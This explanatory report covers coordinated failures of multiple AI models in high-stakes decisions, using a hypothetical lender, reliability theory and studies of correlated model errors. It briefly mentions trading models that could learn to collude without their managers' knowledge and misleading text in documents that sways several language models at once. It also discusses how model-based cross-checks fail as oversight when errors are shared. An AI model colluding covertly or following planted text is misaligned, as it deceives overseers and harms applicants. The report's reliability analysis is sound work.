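# Coordinated failures of AI models in high-stakes decisions: detection, response, recovery and prevention

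## What it means for several AI models to fail together

A coordinated failure happens when several AI models go wrong in the same period for related reasons. They may run on the same broken service, they may have learned the same mistake, or the world may have changed in a way that none of them was built for. The consequences are gravest in high-stakes decision systems, which combine software, staff and rules to decide whether somebody gets a loan, a hospital bed, a benefit payment or a job interview. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and transport operators run such systems, and many now use more than one AI model in them. In this report, the operator is the organisation that uses the models, and the provider is the company that supplies a model or the service it runs on.

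"Coordinated" describes the pattern of the errors and doesn't imply intent, since models can fail together without communicating. Deliberate collusion is a different problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) distinguishes the risk that trading models could learn to collude without their managers' knowledge from the risk that many firms could misprice credit because of a weakness in a common model.

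### How several models enter one decision

In the simplest arrangement of several models, one produces an answer and another checks it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes this as a default tool for overseeing AI, at least for language models, the programs that read and write text. Models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human reviewers. Operators can also put the same question to a group of models and take a vote, or chain models in sequence, so that one reads a document, the next calculates something from it and another drafts the decision. Several models can also affect one person's life without being designed to work together, when different firms each apply their own model to the same public.

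An imaginary lender decides 10,000 loan applications a day with three models. A reading model, a language model from an outside provider, extracts the applicant's income and debts from payslips and bank statements and recommends accepting or declining. A scoring model, built by the lender, combines those figures with the applicant's credit record to estimate the chance of repayment. A checking model, a language model from a different provider, reviews the whole file and gives its own verdict. When all three favour the same decision, it goes out without human review. When they differ, the file goes to an underwriter, an employee who decides loans by hand. Each model, taken alone, is wrong on 5% of applications, or 500 a day, where "wrong" means that a careful underwriter with the correct facts would have decided otherwise.

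This lender is somewhat ahead of the practice the Bank of England described in April 2025. Some firms were then using AI in pre-screening, application scoring, pricing and provisioning (setting money aside for loans that may go bad), but mostly through established statistical techniques. The Bank judged AI in credit risk management as a whole to be in its infancy. The example is useful because it combines a check, a vote and a sequence, and because rival lenders with their own models see many of the same applicants.

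### Three routes: concentration, correlation, contagion

In a concentration failure, several models depend on one component, and that component fails. Most people think of this route because something visibly breaks. The lender's reading and checking models come from different providers, but if both providers rent their computers from the same cloud company, one outage there stops both models. The same thing happens in ordinary software. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused IT outages around the world, including in banking and payment services. Buying from more suppliers gives only partial protection, because separate products can rest on the same models or cloud services, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports from a study by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen.

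Failures are correlated when separate models, each working as its makers intended, give the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a case in which four models had to calculate the energy of a chemical reaction. All four reported 1900 kilojoules per mole, but the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in other units. All four had learned the convention of giving such results per mole. At the lender, the equivalent would be three models that all learned from past loans to treat irregular income as a risk, and so all decline a freelance nurse with good total earnings.

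Language models often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from 71 on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

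They also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to do the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, so the 20% is not a count of errors. But the result does show that applying to another firm may do little to help an applicant whom the models have misjudged. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal treatment of it, which found that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements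 would.

Contagion needs a connection between the models, through which one model's error becomes another's input. If the lender's reading model records a weekly wage as a monthly one, the applicant's income appears to be about a quarter of its true size. The scoring model then calculates correctly from a false figure. If the checking model relies on the extracted figures rather than the payslip, it finds no inconsistency.

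Something close to this happened to real lenders in 2022. Equifax, a US company that keeps records of people's borrowing and sells credit scores based on them, introduced "test code" into a live server that ran a scoring model, and then sold inaccurate scores, as the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, later found. Lenders used those scores in their own decisions. This was contagion for a single lender, because the faulty model was upstream, and concentration for the lending market as a whole, because many firms bought from the same source. An incident can therefore fit more than one route, but telling the routes apart is still useful because the remedies differ. A spare provider helps when a component breaks, but it helps much less when both providers' models have learned the same thing, and not at all when both use the same false number.

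### The usual shared causes

Whatever the route, a shared cause lies behind a coordinated failure. Six turn up again and again.

| Shared cause | What it could look like at the lender |
|---|---|
| Common base model | The reading and checking models have different brand names, but both providers built them on the same underlying model |
| Overlapping training data | All three models learned from records in which irregular income went with missed payments |
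| Shared data feed | A credit bureau sends wrong records, and every model takes them as true |
| Simultaneous update | A provider changes a setting overnight, and every product that uses its model changes with it |
| A change in the world | Interest rates jump, and the repayment patterns that the models learned no longer hold |
| One attack that works on several models | Misleading text in an applicant's document sways both language models |

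An operator often cannot tell whether two models share a base model or were trained on overlapping data. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made more similar errors. They also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. An operator who buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

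AI models can also fail together because they share underlying components. The Bank of England describes a scenario in which many lenders build on the same freely available model parts or data collections, and a single undiscovered error in these leads them all to misjudge risk and lend to the wrong borrowers or at the wrong price. It also warns that AI models may perform poorly in shocks that have no precedent in their data, and that a security weakness in a widely used model would make the whole system vulnerable. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* likewise notes that one hostile input can cause a whole group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to fail at once if they share a foundation.

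### Visible and silent failures

Some failures are obvious, though they can still do great damage. When a cloud service goes down, for example, the models running on it stop responding, applications pile up, and someone reports the problem within minutes.

In a silent failure, the models keep responding normally but their answers are wrong. Response times and output format look normal, and the lender's dashboards show no problem. Members of a consortium on AI in UK finance made a similar distinction in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) and noted that correlated errors may become apparent only when someone compares firms.

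A coordinated failure in lending can go unnoticed for a long time because the feedback that would expose it comes late or never. An applicant whom the lender wrongly declines seldom learns that the refusal was a mistake, and one whom it wrongly accepts may pay for months before missing an instalment. Meanwhile, the failure window, the period during which decisions may have been affected, keeps growing. Fortune (2022) reported that Equifax sent out wrong credit scores from mid-March to early April 2022. Equifax found the coding error in March and had fixed it by 8 April, but according to Legal Newsline it notified the affected lenders and insurers only during the summer. A lender with 10,000 applications a day would have made about 210,000 decisions in three weeks. Equifax said at the time that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision. In August 2026, The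 Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the company would pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit over the error, with compensation for around 4 million people.

Updates can also cause silent failures and hide their common origin. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the drop to three unrelated product changes. Each affected a different slice of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The tool never went down, and the underlying model had not changed. A lender whose reading model sat behind a similar product would have faced the same puzzle, with fewer users in a position to complain.

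### Why agreement is weak reassurance

An obvious defence against silent failure is to have models check one another and treat disagreement as a warning. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent. If the errors of the lender's three models are independent, all three are wrong together on about one application a day, and they disagree on roughly 1,425, which go to the underwriters. If the three always err on the same applications, each is still wrong on 5% and looks as accurate as before, but all 500 wrong decisions now go out unanimously. The underwriters then receive no files, so the models appear to them to be working better than when their errors were independent.

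Real groups of models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models sorted 100 items from maths tutoring conversations by what had gone wrong for the student. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers human raters had settled on. Before the human raters discussed their differences, they had agreed with each other less than the models did, so their answers are open to dispute. But anyone who saw only the agreement among the models would have overestimated how reliable the models' labels were.

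Gorbett and colleagues measured the problem more directly by having pairs of models judge fixed claims as true or false. In the worst setting, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. That figure does not transfer to a bank, because the researchers paired each false claim with its true opposite, which left far more room for false acceptances than an ordinary caseload would. At the lender, where each model is wrong on 5% of cases, unanimous errors cannot exceed 5%. But the researchers also observed that agreement looks the same from outside whether both models are right or both share an error, and this applies to a bank too.

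Agreement between models is still useful. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that it can beat specially trained grading models at identifying sound reasoning. On the same evidence, however, checks based on agreement cannot detect an error when every model holds the same misconception. These cases are coordinated failures, so an operator also needs evidence from outside the models.

### What a playbook is

Operators who take the possibility of coordinated failure seriously write a playbook in advance that specifies which signs should start a response, who has the authority to act, and what they do next. Its stages are detect, confirm, contain, fall back, review, repair, restart and prevent.

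The misread payslips show how these steps fit together. On a Monday, the reading model's provider ships an update, and the model starts recording weekly wages as monthly ones. The lender regularly tests its models on known-answer cases, which are test applications with an established correct answer, and on Wednesday the models get several wrong. This is *detection*, and at this point the lender only suspects a failure. Underwriters *confirm* it by comparing the extracted incomes in a sample of recent refusals with the payslips. They find the same mistake throughout, and see that the scoring and checking models passed it along. The manager on duty then *contains* the failure by stopping automatic decisions for anyone with a weekly wage.

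Those people still need an answer, so the lender *falls back* on another way of deciding, in this case underwriters with the original documents. This is hard if the lender has only enough underwriters for the files on which its models normally disagree. Meanwhile, the lender begins a look-back *review* of the decisions made since Monday to find the people it wrongly turned down and those it lent to on the wrong terms. The *repair* may be a rollback, a return to the earlier version of the reading model, if the provider still offers it. Before the *restart*, the lender runs the repaired models alongside the underwriters for some days and compares results. To *prevent* a repeat, it has the checking model read payslips directly and asks the provider for notice of updates.

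The stages overlap, and the order of the early ones is debatable. A lender that confirms a fault before containing it issues up to 10,000 more decisions for each day it spends checking. But if it suspends its models after every odd result, it will spend much of the year on its fallback, which brings delays and human errors.

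## What probability theory says about models failing together

If their errors are independent, the lender's three models are all wrong on about one of the 10,000 applications a day, because their error rates multiply (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%). This is the main statistical argument for adding a second and a third model, since each cuts unanimous errors by a factor of twenty. But the multiplication is valid only if knowing that one model is wrong about an application doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong too, and real models seldom meet that condition.

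### Two models

Statisticians measure the departure from independence with a correlation coefficient. To get it for two models, the lender scores each application 1 if a model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and then calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of scores. The result, r, is the pairwise error correlation. It is 0 when the errors have no link and 1 when the two models err on exactly the same cases. A negative r means that each model tends to be right where the other is wrong. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the definition of r rearranges into a formula for joint errors:

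P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. For two of the lender's models, with error rates of 5% and an r of 0.4, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215. Both models are wrong on 2.15% of applications, more than eight times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the other is wrong too in 43% of cases (2.15 divided by 5). If the second model is used to check the first, it gets only 57% of the first model's mistakes right, compared with 95% if their errors were independent.

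The formula is exact whatever the reason the errors coincide, but r is hard to measure and interpret. The lender can calculate it only on applications whose correct answer is known. r can reach 1 only if the two models have equal error rates. If one model errs on 5% of cases and the other on 10%, r cannot exceed about 0.69, even if the weaker model repeats every error of the better one. The 60% that Kim and colleagues reported for pairs of language models is not a value of r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

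### Three models or more

The three pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three models fail together. Suppose every model errs on 5% of applications and every pair has an r of 0.4. The two models in each pair are then both wrong on 215 applications a day, but these may be three separate sets of 215 or the same 215 each time. The table shows both extremes, with independence for comparison.

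| Models wrong on an application | Independent errors | r = 0.4, joint errors only in pairs | r = 0.4, joint errors always in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,574 | 9,145 | 8,930 |
| One | 1,354 | 210 | 855 |
| Two | 71 | 645 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 215 |

The all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every model in a group is wrong, can therefore range from 0% to 2.15%. The lender could not determine the rate from its own statistics on agreement. Its models disagree on 855 applications a day in both of the correlated columns, so the underwriters receive the same number of files whether the lender makes no unanimous errors a day or 215.

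A lender that followed the majority instead of requiring unanimity would have the opposite preference. The majority would be wrong 215 times a day in the fourth column and 645 times in the third, which is more than the 500 errors any single model makes.

Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations together do not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. The result is classical, but Chen argues that companies deciding whether to combine language models usually look at the average pairwise correlation when they should count joint failures directly. His measurements on 67 models suggest that estimates based on pairwise correlations often understate how frequently all the models fail together.

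The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any rule that picks one of the models' answers. When every answer is wrong, the one the rule picks is wrong too, so the rule's accuracy can be at most 1 minus the all-wrong rate. This applies to majority votes, routers that send each case to the model most likely to get it right, and cascades that use an expensive model when a cheaper one has low confidence. For the lender, the ceiling is between 97.85% and 100%, compared with 95% accuracy for a single model. Actual accuracy can be far below the ceiling. In the third column of the table, the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote is right only 93.55% of the time.

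To exceed the ceiling, a system that can only accept or decline must overrule a unanimous verdict. The ceiling does not apply to a system that writes a new answer or calls in a person.

Joint failures are rare, so measuring their rate directly takes many cases. If the lender checks 1,000 random applications against the truth and finds none that all three models got wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 30 such errors a day.

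### The effective number of models

Researchers often convert r into a more intuitive figure, the effective number of models: how many independent models would give the same protection as the correlated group. For M models with an average pairwise error correlation of r, it is

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

Three models at r = 0.4 are equivalent to 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7, independent models. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in the same household or district giving similar answers. It gives the number of independent scores whose average would vary as much as the average of M correlated scores. As M grows, the result approaches an upper limit of 1/r, which is 2.5 at r = 0.4. Ten models at that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

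Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Using a single average assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that does not need this assumption gave almost the same answer.

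The average correlation between models may not show which ones are redundant. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges for e-commerce labels provided about as much information as 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another judge from a family already on the panel helped little.

The panel of 21 judges outperformed every one of its members, while Kohli's panel of nine did no better than its best judge. A panel with a low effective number can therefore still be useful, and a higher number doesn't guarantee that a panel will beat its best member.

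The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline organs and lesions in medical images, where quality varies by degree. They counted the lowest-scoring third of outlines as failures and found that groups of four models were worth an average of 1.56 to 2.92 independent models, depending on the task. Their estimates hold only for that threshold. A lender whose models set interest rates would likewise have to decide whether an error of half a percentage point counts as a failure.

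The effective number depends only on M and r, so, like r, it doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. It is 1.7 in both correlated columns of the table, although one has no unanimous errors and the other has 215 a day. The lender also has no justification for using it as an exponent to estimate unanimous errors. Raising 5% to the power of 1.67 gives about 0.7%, or 68 unanimous errors a day, which looks plausible but matches neither column.

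### One shock that hits every model

To narrow the range, an operator needs some idea of why the errors coincide. Nuclear engineers faced this problem because one flood or maintenance mistake can disable all the pumps a plant has for the same job. In 1974 they introduced the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which the model assumes disable every redundant component at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, affects only that component.

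Suppose three lending models each err on 5% of 10,000 daily applications, and a tenth of each model's errors have a common cause. That cause makes all three wrong together on 0.5% of applications, and each model errs independently on another 4.5%. The all-wrong rate is 0.5% plus 0.045³, or about 0.51%. That is 51 applications a day, compared with about one if all errors were independent. The common cause accounts for 50 of the 51, and adding more models subject to it would not remove any of those 50.

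Chen uses the same structure, which he calls a common-shock model, to show why pairwise figures mislead more as a group grows. The lender's numbers (5% errors, r = 0.4) are consistent with something making every model wrong on 2.06% of applications, and each model erring independently on 3% of the rest. Three models would then all be wrong on 206 applications a day, and ten models would all be wrong on the same number.

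An average of 206 bad decisions a day could mean 206 every day, or it could mean that the models get every application wrong on seven and a half days a year and make independent errors the rest of the time. The second pattern is a coordinated failure, but a lender that measured the correlation r only in months without such a day would find it to be zero.

*A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) found 20 versions of the model and described it as the de facto standard, since the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The review reports that the original version works well for low redundancy, such as a pair of components, but is too pessimistic for larger groups, partly because real common causes often disable only some of the components. Later versions add parameters for these partial failures.

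The standard's formula also uses separate factors for dangerous failures that diagnostic tests detect and those they miss. An operator of AI models could likewise use separate factors for visible and silent failures. Finding a value for β is harder. Engineers estimate it from operating records, or from experts who score a design on criteria such as how similar and how well separated its components are. AI models have short records, and an update can make even those obsolete.

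### Some cases are harder than others

Errors can also coincide without any common event. In 1985, when engineers hoped to make flight software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the results vote, a NASA memorandum explained why this would disappoint. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programs that competent teams might write for one specification. For each possible input, some share of that population would fail. This share, θ, is in effect the input's difficulty. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, that gives

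P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate. A variance is zero only if θ is the same everywhere. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose two coins are flipped under the same condition, chosen at random from two equally likely ones. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent, even though neither coin influences the other.

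Suppose that 11.6% of the lender's applications are hard, perhaps because the applicant's income is irregular. Each model gets 43% of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other models, and makes no other mistakes. Each model is again wrong on 5% of all applications, and each pair again has an r of 0.4. All three models are wrong on about 92 applications a day, compared with 206 under the common shock. With ten models, there is about one unanimous error every four days, compared with 206 every day under the common shock. Whether extra models would help this lender depends almost entirely on which of the two explanations is right, and that can't be determined from r.

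Eckhardt and Lee also showed that wrongly assuming independence can lead engineers to use too few programs. In a hypothetical example they considered reasonable, programs failed on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs, and only a tenth of the programs failed on even the hardest inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would order five versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen. On inputs that more than half of the population of programs gets wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

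A recent experiment fits this account. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write versions of a program to a specification for missile-launch decisions, then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed a screening test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Voting still reduced failures a good deal, from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three.

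The theory makes two main assumptions, and an operator of AI models can easily break both. One is that the versions are random draws from a single population. A lender that buys the two highest-ranked models isn't drawing at random, and it may also combine quite different kinds of model. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which teams use different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. Failures can then be negatively correlated, and the group does better than it would if they were independent. Littlewood and Miller show only that this is possible, so a lender would have to measure whether it holds for its own models.

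The other assumption is that the mix of inputs stays the same. A jump in interest rates changes the mix, including the share of hard cases. The models change too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that Eckhardt and Lee's approach describes the versions at a single point in time, while debugging may make them both more reliable and less diverse.

In Eckhardt and Lee's sense, a case is hard if the models tend to fail on it, even if people find it easy. What people find hard is also a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. Kohli grouped test items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, and compared the panel's accuracy with what nine independent judges would have achieved on items of the same difficulty. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and at most 14% with a finer grouping.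 An operator that watches only the cases its staff find difficult could miss most of the shared errors.

### When decisions change what the models predict

All the results so far treat the correct answer as fixed. When many models make decisions about the same market, their decisions can change that answer. Suppose several lenders' models wrongly underestimate the creditworthiness of the restaurants in one town, and the lenders cut lending to them by $10 million. Some restaurants close, their suppliers lose business, and the town's repayment records get worse. The lenders then use those records in their next round of decisions and cut lending again.

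If each round produces a further cut r' times the size of the last (r' measures feedback, and is not the r of the earlier formulas), the total is the original cut times 1 + r' + r'² + …, which adds up to

1 / (1 − r')

At r' = 0.5, the multiplier is 2 and the $10 million becomes $20 million. At 0.8, the multiplier is 5 and the total is $50 million. At 1 or above, the sum grows without limit, so in practice something outside the formula has to stop the process.

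Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive this multiplier for a financial market in which many investors trade on AI predictions. To get r', they multiply the share of investors who use AI, the correlation between the AI systems' signals, and the strength with which prices feed back into the asset's value, then divide by a measure of how strongly trades move prices. If any of these first three quantities is zero, r' is zero and the multiplier is 1. Correlated models make prices more volatile even without feedback, but in this theory they amplify a shock only when there is feedback.

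Meng and Chen estimate that r' is between 0.15 and 0.35, based on the holdings that nearly 11,000 US institutional investors reported between 2013 and 2024. These values are much lower than the 0.5 and 0.8 used above, and would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The estimate is uncertain because they inferred the strength of feedback from how long gaps between price and estimated value last, which they acknowledge does not isolate the effect of AI predictions. They also point out that any model with a feedback loop yields a multiplier of this form, so the formula is not evidence for their particular account of AI.

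Their exact expressions assume that traders and prices respond in proportion to what they observe, and the simple sum assumes that r' stays constant from round to round. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a crisis. Rival lenders may step in and weaken the feedback loop, or run short of money and strengthen it. In Meng and Chen's model, r' also rises faster than the share of investors who use AI, so an estimate from a period of low adoption would understate later feedback.

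Feedback also corrupts the evidence an operator would use to find the error. A restaurant that closes because nobody would lend to it enters the records as a failed business, which makes the original refusal look correct. A lender that measures its models against such outcomes will underestimate their error rate.

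## What laboratory tests find about shared errors

Researchers can count shared errors directly in a laboratory test because they know the correct answers and the models' decisions can't change them. The classic experiment predates language models. Engineers assumed that programs written separately would rarely fail together, and by the mid-1980s they were running pairs of such programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

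Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers gave them all the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

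Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Some mistakes were simple. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code and found two patterns. Some programmers had made equivalent errors in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made quite different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs, so two programs can fail together without containing the same bug.

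Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with coding agents, and their 48 AI-written programs also failed together more often than they would by chance. Programs from different companies' agents, in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

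Their results also show that voting among three programs can correct a mistake made by one program but not a mistake shared by two. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419, because the other two programs outvoted the bad one. The remaining 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures each, so much of the drop from 387 to 131 failures came from outvoting that one program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) found a similar partial benefit on 224 coding problems with twelve models. Groups of three or five programs gained only 43% to 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have given them, and less than 30% when one model had written the whole group.

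### Two models, one wrong answer

Besides the 71 models whose wrong answers matched 60% of the time, Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The leaderboard has 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks. Every pair matched more often than chance would predict.

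Kim and colleagues then estimated what raises the rate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. Together, the factors they measured explained between a third and three fifths of the variation between pairs, so an operator could not predict how often two particular models would match on wrong answers from their makers and test scores.

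The same researchers also tried a task closer to a real decision, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. Two models from different companies typically departed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, so some of these departures may be reasonable differences of opinion.

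The matching rate does not measure how often two models are wrong together, which is what a lender needs to know. It is also meaningless for models that can only accept or decline, because two models that are both wrong about an application must have given the same answer.

Different measures of shared error can give very different results on the same test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7%, so an operator would have made fewer errors by using only the best single model, which was wrong on 9.5%.

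Requiring all the models to agree helps, but less than the number of models suggests. The nine models in Kohli's panel were all wrong on 5.1% of items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. A unanimous answer from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

### When every model is wrong

Chen measured the all-wrong rate on a much larger group, 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading systems of June 2026 to small models that anyone can download. All 67 models were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the 330. On nearly a third of the problems it got wrong, none of the other 66 models gave the right answer.

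Chen compared the 5.2% with the rate that the pairwise correlations would predict. He used a standard statistical model that gives each language model a hidden tendency to fail on each problem and sets the correlation between any two models' tendencies to match how often they fail together. This model predicted that all the language models would fail on 2.3% of problems. In a simpler calculation, the predicted and measured rates matched for pairs of models, but the gap widened as the group grew, and for all 67 models the measured rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. Chen concludes that some problems cause every model to fail at once, much like the common shock in the theory of redundant pumps.

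The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Every model failed on only 17 problems, so the 95% interval for the true all-wrong rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few wrong answer keys would also change the figure noticeably, because a problem with a wrong key looks like one that every model failed. The prediction also depends on the method. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen used the ordinary correlation between errors instead of the correlation between the hidden tendencies, which the method required, and got a 32-fold gap that he now calls spurious.

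Chen repeated the measurement on other material, with very different results.

| Test | All models wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
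| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |

The last two rows come from the same set of science questions. When Chen removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there were now questions that no model got right. Guessing is a likely reason, because when dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one will often pick the right one by luck.

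A lucky guess raises a test score without making the model more reliable, so a lender that tests its models only on accept-or-decline verdicts may underestimate how often they misunderstand the same file. The lender's reading model has to write down an income figure, which is more like the free-response test. The 12.7% is less reliable than the mathematics result because it rests on ten questions and a panel of five AI judges marked the answers. In Chen's other tests, answers were checked automatically, either against known answers or by running the code.

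### Hard for everyone, or flawed in the same way?

These counts don't explain why the models fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. In the self-published study *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) argues that most shared failures among language models have this cause.

Zinner collected existing results for 395 models on 27,842 questions. The typical pair scored 0.498 on a measure of agreement that is 0 when two models fail together no more often than expected from their separate error rates. He then estimated how hard each question was and adjusted the results for it. The median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. The drop is smaller than it looks because the two figures use different measures. Also, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same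 questions to be included. But when Zinner put 1,500 new questions to ten models, the remaining correlation was again small, at 0.068.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found much the same in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once the analysis allowed for difficulty, most of the correlations between models shrank and some became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the earlier study, so the paper partly challenges his own result.

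Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, because both studies estimated how hard each question was from the models' own mistakes. Suppose every lending model has learned to treat irregular income as a bad sign. They will all make mistakes on applications from freelancers with good earnings, the analysis will classify those applications as hard, and the shared flaw won't show up in the results. The leaderboard analysis by Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own difficulty, so even a wrong answer that every model chose counted as a property of the question.

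Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 57 small models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and might be expected to make similar errors. The forests' errors looked unrelated when analysed alone, but a correlation appeared once other kinds of model were included, because the comparison then showed that the "hard" cases were hard mainly for forests. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. Zinner's −0.018 is therefore compatible with models that share no flaws and with models that nearly all share the same ones.

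Testing whether shared errors come from a shared habit or from hard questions requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models under test. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators, which explained little of the panel's shortfall. This measure is imperfect, because people can agree about an item that is still difficult. On the items that all nine models got wrong, 51% of their wrong verdicts were that one sentence contradicted the other, although this was the right verdict for only 16.5% of all items. This pattern also looks more like a shared habit than the effect of hard questions.

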